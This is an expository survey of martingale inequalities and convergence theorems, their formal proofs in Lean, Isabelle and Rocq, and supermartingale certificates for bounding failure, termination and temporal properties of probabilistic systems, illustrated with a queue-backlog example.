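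Other conditions can replace the bound on the stopping time. *Polynomial Invariants for Probabilistic Transition Systems with Unbounded Support* (2026) collects the known versions. If the stopping time is almost surely finite, a bounded martingale is enough. It is also enough for the stopping time to have a finite mean and for the average size of the next step, given the past, to stay below a constant. Doubling violates the bound on step size because its stakes grow without limit. A non-negative supermartingale needs no extra condition, but gives only the inequality E[f_τ] ≤ E[f_0].

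For the stopped backlog, let τ be the first time the level is 0 or 10. Up to τ, the martingale (7/3)^level stays between 1 and (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,783.7. It starts at (7/3)³, about 12.70, so the probability *p* of reaching 10 satisfies

12.70 = 4,783.7 *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*).

This gives *p* ≈ 0.00245, matching the value from solving the chain's equations. Mathlib's theorem covers only bounded stopping times, so the Lean proof applies it to the earlier of τ and *N*, then lets *N* tend to infinity using dominated convergence.

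### The maximal inequality

Let *f* be a non-negative submartingale and let f*_n be the largest of f_0, …, f_n. Doob's maximal inequality states that, for every ε ≥ 0,

ε · P(f*_n ≥ ε) ≤ ∫_{f*_n ≥ ε} f_n dP ≤ E[f_n].

To prove it, let τ be the first time *f* is at least ε, or *n* if that does not happen by time *n*. Let *A* be the event f*_n ≥ ε. On *A* we have f_τ ≥ ε, so ε P(*A*) is at most the integral of f_τ over *A*. Outside *A*, τ equals *n*, so f_τ equals f_n. Optional stopping gives E[f_τ] ≤ E[f_n], so the integral of f_τ over *A* is at most that of f_n.

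Markov's inequality gives the bound E[f_n]/ε for the single time *n*, and Doob's gives the same bound for the maximum over all times up to *n*. For example, the number of arrivals in *k* steps minus 0.3*k* is a square-integrable martingale, so its square is a submartingale. After 1,000 steps the mean of the square is 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 210. The number of arrivals therefore stays within 50 of its mean at all 1,000 steps with probability at least 1 − 210/2,500 = 0.916.

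A second inequality of Doob's bounds the L^p norm of the maximum f*_n by *p*/(*p* − 1) times that of f_n, for *p* > 1. In December 2025 Mathlib's documentation listed this result as still to come, but Coelho proves it in the finance library.

### Ville's inequality

If *f* is a non-negative martingale, E[f_n] equals E[f_0], so the bound does not grow with *n*. The events f*_n ≥ *M* grow with *n*, and their union is the event that *f* ever reaches *M*. Its probability is the limit of theirs, which gives

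P(f_n ≥ *M* for some *n*) ≤ E[f_0] / *M*.

Jean Ville published this bound in 1939, and it also holds for non-negative supermartingales. By Doob's decomposition, which Ying and Degenne formalized, a supermartingale *f* is a martingale *g* minus a predictable process that starts at 0 and almost surely never decreases. Since *g* is at least *f* and has the same starting mean, the bound for *g* implies the bound for *f*. One can also apply optional stopping directly to *f* at the earlier of *N* and the first time *f* reaches *M*, then let *N* tend to infinity.

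*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves the bound directly, but the last line of the proof contains a slip that a proof checker would reject. It treats "the supremum of the process is at least *M*" as equivalent to "the process reaches *M* at some time". A process with values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on has supremum 1 but never reaches 1. The bound still holds for the supremum, because one can apply the inequality to thresholds slightly below *M* and take the limit.

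For the stopped backlog, the martingale (7/3)^level gives a bound of (3/7)⁷, or about 0.00266, and supermartingale certificates generalize this calculation. The true probability is slightly smaller because Ville's inequality leaves out the value 1 that the martingale keeps after the queue empties. The bound is also loose when a process jumps past *M*. *Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) divides the bound by the average factor by which the process overshoots, which is 1 here because the level changes by one at a time. *The Exact Ville Identity* (de la Pena and Klass, 2026) replaces the inequality with an exact identity.

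In November 2026, *Learn then Bet*, a paper on when to intervene in an AI agent's work, proved its own finite-horizon version in Lean from Mathlib's definition of a supermartingale. A user can extend it to all steps by taking the limit described above, which requires only that a measure is continuous along increasing unions.

### Counting upcrossings

By Doob's first convergence theorem, a submartingale *f* converges almost surely to a finite, integrable limit if E|f_n| stays below some constant *R*. Ying and Degenne's proof starts from the fact that a real sequence converges if it is bounded and, for every pair of rational numbers *a* < *b*, does not go both below *a* and above *b* infinitely often. There are countably many such pairs, so the proof can treat each one separately.

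An **upcrossing** is a passage from *a* or below to *b* or above. With a deadline *N*, the proof defines times that alternate:

- σ₀ = 0;
- τ_n is the first time from σ_n onwards at which *f* ≤ *a*;
- σ_{n+1} is the first time from τ_n onwards at which *f* ≥ *b*;
- any of these times is *N* if the event does not happen by then.

The number of upcrossings U_N is the largest *n* with σ_n < *N*. Suppose the backlog's levels are 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Then τ₀ = 2, σ₁ = 4, τ₁ = 8 and σ₂ = 10. A deadline of *N* = 12 gives two upcrossings. A deadline of *N* = 10 gives only one, because the definition does not distinguish a crossing completed exactly at the deadline from one that has not happened yet. This does not affect the proof, which later lets *N* grow.

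The deadline comes from the hitting times that Ying and Degenne used to build the crossing times. As written, the definitions are circular, because each τ refers to a σ and each σ to a τ. The Lean code avoids this with an auxiliary function that finds the first time the process is at or below *a* after any given start. The code uses this function to define each σ from earlier σ's alone, then defines the τ's from the σ's.

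The upcrossing estimate is

(*b* − *a*) E[U_N] ≤ E[max(f_N − *a*, 0)].

The proof replaces *f* by max(*f* − *a*, 0), which is again a submartingale and has the same upcrossings, but from 0 to *b* − *a*. If the new process is a share price and a trader holds one share from each τ to the next σ, every completed upcrossing earns at least *b* − *a*. A share still held at time *N* was bought at 0, so it has not lost money, and the total gain is at least (*b* − *a*)U_N.

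The decision to hold a share during a step uses only earlier prices, so the strategy is predictable. The opposite strategy, which holds a share exactly when the first does not, is also predictable, and its average gain is at least 0 because the price is a submartingale. Together the two strategies earn the final price minus the initial one. The first strategy's average gain is therefore at most the mean final price, the right-hand side of the estimate.

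This argument takes a few lines on paper, but in Lean the claim that shifting the process and cutting it off at 0 preserves the upcrossings took almost 100 lines. Ying and Degenne arranged the proof to need as few facts about crossing times as possible. Their statement of the estimate does not assume *a* < *b*, so users don't have to prove it. The assumption is unnecessary because when *a* ≥ *b* the left side is at most 0 and the inequality is trivial.

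To count upcrossings over all time, the proof takes the supremum of U_N over all *N*. In Lean, the supremum of an unbounded set of natural numbers is 0, so a count in the natural numbers would record infinitely many upcrossings as none. The total count therefore takes values in the non-negative reals with infinity. On a probability space its mean is at most (*R* + |*a*|)/(*b* − *a*), so the count is almost surely finite. A path with finitely many upcrossings for every pair *a* < *b* could still tend to infinity in absolute value. By Fatou's lemma, the mean of the lower limit of |f_n| is at most *R*, so this almost surely does not happen.

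Mathlib defines the limit as `limitProcess`, so users can refer to it without unpacking an existence statement each time. The definition gives a limit that is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the filtration, or 0 if no such limit exists.

The theorem implies that the stopped backlog almost surely empties. The backlog's level is a non-negative supermartingale with mean at most 3, so the negated level is a submartingale that satisfies the theorem's condition, and the level converges almost surely. A convergent sequence of whole numbers is eventually constant, and the stopped backlog can stay only at 0.

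### Convergence of the mean

Almost-sure convergence does not guarantee that the means converge to the mean of the limit. The martingale (7/3)^level tends to 1 as the stopped backlog empties, but its mean is 12.70 at every step. The difference comes from histories that become rarer as their levels rise. An almost surely convergent process also converges in L¹, meaning that the average distance to the limit tends to 0, only if the contribution of such histories to the mean vanishes.

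The condition is **uniform integrability**, which analysts and probabilists define differently. Probabilists require the part of E|f_n| that comes from values of at least *C* to tend to 0 as *C* grows, uniformly in *n*. Analysts require the integral of |f_n| over an event to be small, uniformly in *n*, whenever the event has small probability. On a finite measure space, the probabilists' condition is equivalent to the analysts' condition together with a common bound on E|f_n|. Mathlib defines both and connects them through this equivalence.

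An early version of Mathlib's probabilist definition required functions to be strongly measurable. Ying and Degenne found this too strong when proving an L^p version of the law of large numbers, because a variable with the same distribution as a strongly measurable one need not be strongly measurable. The definition now only requires functions to equal a strongly measurable one almost everywhere.

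For a martingale *f*, the L¹ theorem shows that three conditions are equivalent: *f* is uniformly integrable, *f* converges in L¹, and f_n is the conditional expectation of a single integrable variable given F_n. Mathlib states the theorem in three parts, since the first also holds for submartingales:

- a uniformly integrable submartingale converges in L¹;
- if it is a martingale, f_n is the conditional expectation of its limit given F_n;
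- if *g* is integrable and determined by the whole filtration, its conditional expectations given F_n converge to *g*, almost surely and in L¹.

The first part combines almost-sure convergence with Vitali's theorem, by which convergence in measure and uniform integrability imply convergence in L¹. For the second part, f_n is the conditional expectation of f_m whenever *m* ≥ *n*. Conditioning never increases the L¹ distance between two functions, so the distance between f_n and the conditional expectation of the limit is at most the distance between f_m and the limit, which tends to 0 as *m* grows.

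The third part is Lévy's upward theorem, which applies here to the probability that the stopped backlog ever reaches 10, given the levels so far. This probability starts at 0.00245 and changes with each step. By the theorem, it almost surely tends to 1 if the backlog reaches 10 and to 0 if it does not.

### Lévy's Borel–Cantelli lemma

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas determine whether infinitely many of a sequence of events happen. The first shows that almost surely only finitely many do if their probabilities have a finite sum. The second shows that infinitely many do if the sum is infinite and the events are independent. Lévy's version needs no independence. If each event S_n is in F_n, then, up to an event of probability 0, infinitely many of the S_n happen exactly when

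Σ_n P(S_{n+1} | F_n) = ∞.

Suppose a machine crashes with probability 0.1 at each step and engineers halve this probability after every crash. The crashes are not independent, so the ordinary second Borel–Cantelli lemma does not apply. If there were only *k* crashes in total, the conditional crash probability would stay at 0.1 × 2⁻ᵏ after the last one, and the sum of these probabilities over all steps would be infinite. By Lévy's lemma, an infinite sum almost surely implies infinitely many crashes, so the machine almost surely crashes infinitely often, although the crashes become very rare.

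The proof subtracts the sum of the conditional probabilities from the number of events so far. The difference is the martingale part of Doob's decomposition of the count, and it changes by at most 1 per step. The one-sided martingale bound shows that such a martingale almost surely converges on the outcomes where it is bounded above. The count and the sum are therefore almost surely either both finite or both infinite.

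The pen-and-paper proof of the one-sided bound stops the process when it first exceeds a level, which may never happen. Mathlib's stopping times had to be finite at the time, so Ying and Degenne introduced a substitute for the stopped process and proved several lemmas again for it. To avoid this duplication, they proposed allowing infinite stopping times, which Mathlib now does. Mathlib also has two hitting times, `hittingBtwn` with a deadline and `hittingAfter`, which may be infinite. The ordinary second Borel–Cantelli lemma, which Mathlib had lacked, follows from Lévy's generalization by a suitable choice of filtration.

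### Discrete and continuous time in the libraries

In discrete time, Mathlib contains all the results above except Doob's L^p inequality and Ville's inequality. For those two, the user relies on Coelho's library or the short derivation given here. Mathlib also has a conditional form of optional stopping, called the *optional sampling theorem*, which states that if τ is a bounded stopping time and σ is any stopping time, the value of a martingale at the earlier of the two is the conditional expectation of its value at τ, given the information available at time σ.

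Some related theorems are still missing. Claude's formalization of *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026), built on Mathlib, takes the law of the iterated logarithm and a theorem on optimal stopping as hypotheses. Optimal stopping, the theory of choosing the best time to stop, is separate from optional stopping.

The Isabelle material is in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Keskin's first entry defines martingales for discrete and continuous time. In a second entry, Keskin (2024) proves the upcrossing inequality and almost-sure convergence in discrete time, mostly following the Lean proofs. Its convergence theorem assumes that the means of the positive parts of the submartingale are bounded, which is equivalent to Mathlib's condition. Paulson's entry proves optional stopping and that a stopped submartingale is still a submartingale. An Isabelle user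 can derive the maximal inequality from Paulson's theorem by the argument above. In Rocq, Vajjha and colleagues proved almost-sure convergence in 2022 for a theorem on stochastic approximation.

In continuous time, the definitions carry over but most of the theorems above do not. The standard way to extend a discrete theorem is to apply it to finer and finer grids of times. A right-continuous path has the same supremum over a dense countable set of times as over all times, so a bound on the grids gives a bound on the whole path. Ying and Degenne defined upcrossings for general time indices with this method in mind.

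Coelho's library proves that right-continuous martingales bounded in L^p for some *p* > 1 converge almost surely along whole-number times, but it proves only convergence in measure along real times. Convergence in measure means that the probability of being more than any fixed distance from the limit tends to 0.

The Brownian motion package includes local martingales, which stochastic integrals require. *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* defines a **local martingale** as a process for which there are stopping times that increase to infinity such that the process stopped at each of them is a martingale. The definition also sets the stopped process to 0 when the stopping time is 0, so the starting value need not be integrable.

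A local martingale need not be a martingale. Suppose the doubling gambler plays the *n*th round at time 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. If we stop the game after a fixed number of losses, the winnings are a bounded martingale, so the unstopped winnings are a local martingale. But they start at 0 and are almost surely 1 at time 1. Users therefore cannot apply optional stopping to a local martingale without a further condition, even at a fixed time.

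### Choosing a theorem

| Goal | Theorem | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| the exact probability or mean at a random time | optional stopping | a martingale, and a bound on the time or the process |
| a bound up to a fixed step | maximal inequality | a non-negative submartingale and its mean at that step |
| a bound over all steps | Ville's inequality | a non-negative supermartingale and its starting mean |
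| a proof that a process settles down | almost-sure convergence | a submartingale with bounded E\|f_n\| |
| a limit that keeps the mean | L¹ convergence | uniform integrability as well |
| whether something happens infinitely often | Lévy's Borel–Cantelli lemma | conditional probabilities one step ahead |

Ville's inequality is usually the first to try for a safety statement. It needs only a supermartingale, which has to satisfy an inequality at each state. Optional stopping gives an equation, but it needs an exact martingale whose value is known wherever the process can stop. A supermartingale is therefore easier to find, and it still works if the true probabilities are slightly more favourable than those in the model. Doob's maximal inequality suits the held backlog, where (7/3)^level is only a submartingale and its mean grows with the number of steps.

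Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, in *A generalisation of Ville's inequality to monotonic lower bounds and thresholds*, note that nearly all statistical methods that remain valid whenever the user stops collecting data rely on Ville's inequality. The inequality avoids a union bound, which would add up the failure probabilities of all the steps and exceed 1 after enough of them. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) points out the common mistake of using a different random variable with a small mean at each time. This gives only Markov's inequality at each time separately, because Ville's inequality needs one supermartingale for all times.

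If a continuous-time process changes only at jumps, the user can apply the discrete theorems to its values at successive jumps, as long as the goal does not depend on when the jumps occur. For example, the chance that the backlog reaches 10 before it empties depends only on the order of the values.

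## Bounding the chance of failure with supermartingale certificates

Ville's inequality bounds the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a threshold, but the user has to find the supermartingale. For a Markov chain, it is enough to find a function *V* on the states. Write PV(s) for the mean of *V* one step after state *s*. For the backlog at a level *x* above 0,

PV(x) = 0.3 V(x + 1) + 0.7 V(x − 1).

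A **supermartingale certificate** is a function *V* that satisfies an inequality between PV(s) and V(s) at each state s, along with some conditions on its values. A theorem, usually called a proof rule, turns these single-step inequalities into a statement about whole histories.

### Safety for ever

Let *B* be the set of bad states, and suppose that:

- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state;
- V(s) ≥ 1 for every state in *B*;
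- PV(s) ≤ V(s) for every state outside *B*.

Then the chance of ever entering *B* from a state s₀ is at most V(s₀). The proof uses a copy of the chain that freezes when it enters *B*. The mean of *V* never rises in this frozen chain, so *V* along it is a non-negative supermartingale. It reaches 1 if the chain enters *B*, and Ville's inequality gives the bound. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) traces this rule to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner.

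For the stopped backlog, we can take V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10), the martingale (7/3)^level rescaled to equal 1 at level 10. Because V is a martingale, it satisfies the third condition with equality. The rule then bounds the chance of reaching level 10 from level 3 by (3/7)⁷, or about 0.0027, the same bound as before. The exact chance is about 0.00245.

The exact probability of reaching *B*, as a function of the starting state, also satisfies the three conditions. It is the smallest function that does, since every certificate is an upper bound on it. In the held variant the chance of reaching 10 is 1, so every certificate is at least 1 at the starting state.

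A Lean version of the rule must define *PV* when the mean is infinite. Suppose a chain leaves its starting state for level *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …, and all these levels are bad. Let *V* be 0 at the start and 2ᵏ at level *k*. The mean of *V* after one step is infinite, so *V* is not a certificate. But Mathlib's ordinary integral gives 0 for a non-integrable function, so the third condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 at the start. The rule would give failure probability 0 for a chain that always fails at its first step. The formal statement needs either an integrability hypothesis or an integral that takes values in the non-negative reals and infinity.

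### Safety over a fixed number of steps

When failure is certain in the long run, a user can still bound the chance of failure within *N* steps. Suppose *V* is non-negative, at least *M* on the bad set, and rises by at most *c* per step on average outside it, so that PV(s) ≤ V(s) + c. Then the chance of entering the bad set within *N* steps is at most

(V(s₀) + cN) / M.

The proof freezes the chain once it enters the bad set. The sum V(Xₙ) + c(N − n) is then a non-negative supermartingale up to step *N*. It starts at V(s₀) + cN and is at least *M* when the chain enters the bad set.

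In the held backlog, (7/3)^(x−10) rises on average only at level 0, by 0.4 × (3/7)¹⁰, or about 0.000084. With *M* = 1, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.0027 + 0.0836, or about 0.086. A tighter bound comes from the expected time T(x) to reach 10 from level *x*, which is about 20,900 steps from level 0 and 44 fewer from level 3. Let V(x) = T(0) − T(x). V rises by exactly 1 per step on average, starts at 44 and equals 20,900 at level 10, so the bound for 1,000 steps is 1,044/20,900, or about 0.050. Both certificates are valid, but the first gives a bound 1.7 times as large as the second.

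### Termination and reach-avoid

The third rule proves that a chain reaches a target set *A*, for example that a queue empties or a program stops. Suppose *V* is non-negative and, for some fixed ε > 0, PV(s) ≤ V(s) − ε at every state outside *A*. Then the chain almost surely reaches *A*, in at most V(s₀)/ε steps on average. Such a *V* is called a **ranking function**, or ranking supermartingale.

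To prove the rule, we freeze the chain once it enters *A*. After *n* steps, the mean of *V* has fallen by at least ε times the mean number of steps taken before freezing. Since *V* is non-negative, its mean can't have fallen by more than V(s₀). The mean number of steps before freezing is therefore at most V(s₀)/ε for every *n*, and also in the limit.

The level itself is a ranking function for the backlog because it falls by 0.4 per step on average. The mean time to reach 0 from level 3 is therefore at most 3/0.4 = 7.5 steps. If rises and falls were equally likely, the backlog would still almost surely reach 0, but the mean time would be infinite, so no ranking function would exist.

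A **reach-avoid** statement combines the two goals of reaching *A* and avoiding *B* until then. One can prove it with a safety certificate V₀ and a function V₁ that decreases by ε on states in neither set. V₁ is a ranking function for the union of *A* and *B*, so the chain almost surely enters one of them. The probability that it ever enters *B* is at most V₀(s₀), so it reaches *A* first with probability at least 1 − V₀(s₀). For the backlog, taking V₀ = (7/3)^(x−10) and V₁ = *x* gives a probability of at least 0.9973 that the queue empties before reaching 10.

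A single function can also serve both purposes if it falls by ε outside both sets and is at least *M* on *B*. The bound is then 1 − V(s₀)/M. The function 2ˣ falls by 5 percent per step, which is at least 0.1 at every level above 0. Its bound is 1 − 8/1,024, or about 0.992.

Abate and colleagues use two functions to bound the probability of ruin from below for a gambler who starts with 10 and wins each round with probability 0.51. The gambler is eventually ruined with probability (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.6703. The exact probability of escaping ruin can't serve as V₀, since it stays below 1 at every finite fortune, so they treat some large fortune *y* as the bad set. The ranking function is y − x, which falls by 0.02 per round on average because the gambler tends to win. The lower bound on the probability of ruin is 0.62 for *y* = 50, 0.66 for *y* = 100 and 0.6702 for *y* = 200.

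### A termination rule that was false

In 2015 Fioriti and Hermanns published a rule that saves work on nested loops in probabilistic programs by treating each part separately. A loop terminates almost surely if every part of its body does and there is an expression *R* that, on average, no part increases and at least one part decreases by a fixed ε. *R* must also be bounded below whenever the loop starts another round, and its change must be bounded on average, which keeps it integrable.

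Huang, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs*, refuted the rule with a short program:

```
while x ≥ 1:
    y times: if x < 2, add +1 or −1 to x with equal probability
    y := 4 · y
    x := x − 1
```

The inner loop is a fair random walk that stays at 2 once it gets there. If it ends at 2, the last line sets *x* back to 1 and the program starts another round. Otherwise, *x* is now at most 0 and the program stops.

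Let *R* = *x*. The walk doesn't change the mean of *x*, the last line lowers it by 1, and *x* is at least 1 whenever a round starts, so all the rule's conditions hold. But a walk of *y* steps from 1 misses the barrier at 2 with probability only about 0.8/√y. Each round has four times as many steps as the one before, so the chance of stopping halves each round. If *y* starts at 100, the chances are about 0.080, 0.040, 0.020 and so on, and the program runs forever with probability about 0.85.

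The missing condition is that *R* must be non-negative throughout, including in the middle of a round and when the loop ends. In the first round, the walk ends at 2 with probability 0.92. Its mean is still 1, so the walks that miss the barrier must end at about −10.6 on average. In the second round, they end at about −23 on average. The mean therefore falls because of rare, very negative outcomes, while *x* is back at 1 after almost every round. Replacing *x* with max(*x*, 0) restores non-negativity, but the mean of max(*x*, 0) falls by only 0.080 in the first round and 0.040 in the second, so no fixed ε works.

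Fioriti and Hermanns addressed a related problem. They gave a counterexample to a simpler rule, in which *R* is not integrable, and added the bounded-change condition to exclude it. The proof of the ranking rule still contains a false step, which discards the final mean of *V* on the grounds that it is at least 0. In a proof assistant, this step leaves the goal 0 ≤ V, which the user must prove or add as a hypothesis.

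Huang and colleagues repair the rule without requiring non-negativity. Their function may depend on the position in the program as well as on the variables. It must fall by at least ε on average at every statement, and each change must lie in a fixed interval [a, b] on every run. A concentration inequality then implies that the function is very unlikely to still be above its lower bound after many steps. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the outer loop almost surely stops. The repaired rule still assumes that the body terminates.

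The example is a gambler who plays between one and nine rounds of a 13-slot roulette game before checking whether any money is left. The certificate is the gambler's money plus small corrections for each program position, with ε = 4/299 and changes that lie in an interval of length 3. With these values, the bound on the probability of still playing shrinks by a factor of *e* only about every 25,000 statements. This is enough to prove almost-sure termination, but it gives little information about how long the game lasts.

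### Temporal properties

"The queue empties infinitely often" is an **ω-regular property**, one that a finite automaton can recognise by reading an infinite history. It is neither a safety nor a termination property. The ω-regular properties include everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". To verify such a property, one runs the automaton alongside the Markov chain and treats the pairs of states as the states of a larger Markov chain.

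With a suitable automaton, the property becomes a list of conditions, each given by a pair of sets (*A*, *B*) and requiring the larger chain to visit *A* only finitely often or *B* infinitely often. Abate and colleagues attach a non-negative function to each pair. On average, the function falls by ε at states in *A* but not *B*, rises by at most a constant at states in *B*, and doesn't rise elsewhere. If these conditions hold everywhere, the property holds with probability 1, because a non-negative function cannot keep falling on average through infinitely many visits to *A* without visits to *B* to raise it.

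The held backlog needs one pair, where *A* is the set of all levels and *B* contains only level 0. The level itself is the certificate. On average, it falls by 0.4 per step from any level above 0 and rises by 0.3 from level 0, so the queue empties infinitely often with probability 1.

For properties that hold with probability below 1, the conditions need only hold in a region *I*, and another function V₀ bounds the probability of leaving *I*. The property then holds with probability at least 1 − V₀(s₀). Applying the same method to the automaton for the opposite property gives an upper bound. In the gambler's game, starting from a fortune of 50, the method shows that the fortune eventually stays above 100 forever, without first falling below 10, with probability between 0.80 and 0.81.

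*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a different automaton, whose set of accepting states must be visited infinitely often. Its safety function V is at most some η < 0 at the start, is at least 0 at bad states, and falls by ε per step on average, with all changes in an interval of length *M*. The failure probability is then at most exp(8ηε/M²). This bound comes from applying the safety rule to exp(8εV/M²), which can be shown to be a supermartingale. For the backlog, the linear function x − 10 becomes exp(0.8(x − 10)) and gives a bound of 0.0037 instead of 0.0027.

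One example is a walk on the real line whose steps are uniform between −2 and 1, and which stops moving if it passes 100. The property to verify is that the walk, starting between 2 and 3, visits the negative half-line infinitely often. The safety function −9 + (5/16)x, with η = −8, ε = 5/32 and *M* = 1, bounds the probability of failure by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

### When a certificate exists

A rule is **complete** if every system with the property has a certificate. Abate and colleagues prove that a good enough region *I* always exists for properties that don't depend on any finite part of the history. Let h(s) be the probability that the property holds from state *s*. Along a run, *h* is a martingale, and by Lévy's upward theorem it tends to 1 if the property holds and to 0 otherwise. Once *h* reaches 0 it stays there, so on almost every run with the property, *h* stays above some positive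 number. For large *k*, the region where *h* is at least 1/k therefore contains all but a small fraction of these runs, and a run that never leaves the region almost surely has the property. For finite chains there is a region with no error.

The functions attached to the pairs are a weaker point, because a fixed decrease is possible only if the expected number of steps is finite, as Henzinger and colleagues say of their own certificates. In an example from Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), a gambler tosses a fair coin while solvent but wins with probability only (1 − ε)/2 while in debt. The gambler almost surely ends in debt forever, but the expected time to go from a profit into debt is infinite, so no function can fall by a fixed amount at each solvent state.

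The method replaces the fixed decrease with an absorbing region *J*, here the set of all debts, and requires two conditions. First, from *J*, the chance of ever returning to *A* (the solvent states) must be below some number less than 1. For ε = 0.1, it is at most 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Second, from every state, the chain must almost surely reach *J* after at least one step. The chain therefore almost surely visits *J* infinitely often. The chance of returning to *A*, calculated from the current state, tends to 1 on runs that visit *A* infinitely often and to 0 on the rest. Since this chance is at most 0.82 at every visit to *J*, it must tend to 0.

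Proving the second fact is an almost-sure termination problem, and some rules for such problems don't require a fixed decrease. For the fair coin, the convergence argument used to show that the stopped backlog almost surely empties also shows that the gambler almost surely goes into debt. Abate and Ichtchenko combine these rules with their decomposition to obtain certificates for ω-regular properties on countable state spaces. The certificates are complete for properties that hold with probability 1, and complete up to any ε > 0 for lower probabilities.

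### Searching for a certificate

Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but a program may still fail to find it. The usual method is to fix a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and use a solver to look for coefficients that satisfy the inequalities. The degree of the polynomial limits how tight the bound can be. The comparison below shows three polynomial certificates and the exponential one for the stopped backlog.

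| V(x) | Bound on reaching 10 from level 3 |
|---|---|
| x / 10 | 0.3 |
| (x² + 0.5x) / 105 | 0.1 |
| (x³ + 3.5x) / 1,035 | 0.036 |
| (7/3)^(x−10) | 0.0027 |

The cubic satisfies the inequality at every whole number above 0 but fails for real numbers between 1 and 1.5. A solver that treats the level as a real number would therefore reject the cubic.

Abate and colleagues used the solver Z3 to bound the probability of the gambler's ruin from a fortune of 10, whose true value is 0.670. Polynomials of degree 2, 3, 4 and 5 gave lower bounds of 0.380, 0.545, 0.601 and 0.621, with the time rising from 9 to 88 seconds. An exponential template gave an upper bound of 0.671. From a fortune of 50, the probability of reaching 100 before falling below 10 is 0.828. Degree 2 gave only the range 0.610 to 1, while degree 5 gave 0.807 to 0.880 in 59 seconds. The same method can choose a controller's parameters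 together with its certificate, which took between 0.7 and 13 seconds in five tests.

Neural networks are a more flexible template. One program, the learner, trains the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the inequalities fail. A second program, the verifier, looks for a state that violates them and adds it to the training data. Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić published a framework of this kind in 2023.

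The verifier can't test every state of a continuous space one by one. A common method uses a grid and bounds how fast the functions can change. Suppose that *V* changes by at most L_V times the distance between two states, and that the same noise sends two states to next states at most L_f times as far apart. Then V − PV changes by at most L_V(1 + L_f)δ over a distance δ. If every state lies within δ of a grid point, it is enough to check

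PV(g) ≤ V(g) − L_V(1 + L_f)δ

at every grid point *g*. The mean PV(g) is an integral over the noise. To bound it from above, the verifier splits the noise into cells, bounds *V* on the next states from each cell, and weights these bounds by the cells' probabilities.

The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of state variables. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and a certificate that falls by at least 0.01 everywhere, δ must be at most 0.0025, so grid points can be 0.005 apart. If each variable has a range of 10, one variable needs 2,000 points, two need 4 million and three need 8 billion. A verifier can use fewer points by making the grid fine only where the decrease is small. An exactly balanced certificate, like (7/3)^(x−10), never passes the test because it leaves no margin for the error between grid points.

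### Monitoring a running system

Because the safety rule holds from every state, V(Xₙ) also bounds the chance of a future failure once the system is running, given the history so far. For the backlog this bound is 0.034 at level 6 and 0.079 at level 7, so an operator who wants to act when the bound exceeds 0.05 would set the alarm at level 7.

The rule also limits how often the alarm sounds. Rescaling *V* to equal 1 at level 7 shows that the stopped backlog reaches that level from 3 with probability at most (3/7)⁴, or about 0.034; the exact probability is 0.031. An alarm therefore means that something unlikely has happened or that the model is wrong, for instance because jobs arrive more often than assumed. The monitor only evaluates *V* at the current state, which takes little computation even if the search for *V* took hours.

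### Which rules have machine-checked proofs

Formal versions of these rules mostly concern probabilistic programs rather than chains. Their main tool is the **weakest preexpectation**, which generalizes the weakest precondition. For a program *C* and a non-negative function *X* of its variables' final values, wp(C, X) is the expected value of *X* after *C* runs, as a function of the initial values. Runs that don't terminate contribute 0.

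*Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification* (Bøving and Matheja, 2026) proves in Lean that the rules for calculating wp agree with the program's behaviour as a random process. The paper models programs as Markov decision processes and builds the measure on infinite paths from Mathlib's infinite products. The construction draws a next state for every finite path, because if it drew only one per state, a program that returned to the same state would always repeat its earlier move.

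The preexpectation of a loop is the least fixed point of an equation, in the same way that the probability of reaching a set is the least solution of a chain's equations. Bøving and Matheja's rule for upper bounds uses this fact. If one round of the loop does not increase a function *I* on average, and *I* is at least *X* where the loop stops, then wp is at most *I*. The stopped backlog becomes

`while 0 < x < 10 { x := x + 1 [0.3] x := x − 1 }`

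where the number in brackets is the probability of the left-hand command. Let *X* be 1 if the loop ends at 10 and 0 if it ends at 0. The function I(x) = (7/3)^(x−10) satisfies the conditions, and the theorem gives the bound 0.0027. To bound the time to empty, drop the upper limit, add a command that counts one unit per round, and take I(x) = 2.5x. One round costs 1 and lowers *I* by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 on average, so the expected number of rounds from level 3 is at most 7.5.

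The Lean theorems also cover choices that the program leaves open, whether they are resolved in the best or the worst way. If a scheduler may switch the backlog's machine to economy mode, in which the level rises with probability 0.4, the certificate must not rise on average in either mode. The function 1.5^(x−10) meets this condition and bounds the chance of reaching 10 under the worst scheduler by 0.059, compared with an exact value of 0.042.

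For quantities that are at most 1, a companion calculus adds the probability that the program never terminates to the expected value, and gives lower bounds on the sum. The proof was harder because this calculus defines loops by greatest instead of least fixed points. Bøving and Matheja relate it to a new calculus with least fixed points by replacing each quantity *Y* with 1 − *Y* and swapping best and worst choices. The user still has to prove termination to turn the companion calculus's bounds into lower bounds on wp.

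| Result | Proof assistant | Who |
|---|---|---|
| upper-bound certificates for reaching a set in a finite decision process, with a verified program that checks them | Isabelle/HOL | Hölzl |
| wp and expected running time agree with a decision process | Isabelle/HOL | Hölzl |
| wp with conditioning, and its companion for lower bounds, agree with a decision process; loop rules for both | Lean | Bøving and Matheja |
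| Ville's inequality for a fixed number of steps | Lean | *Learn then Bet* |

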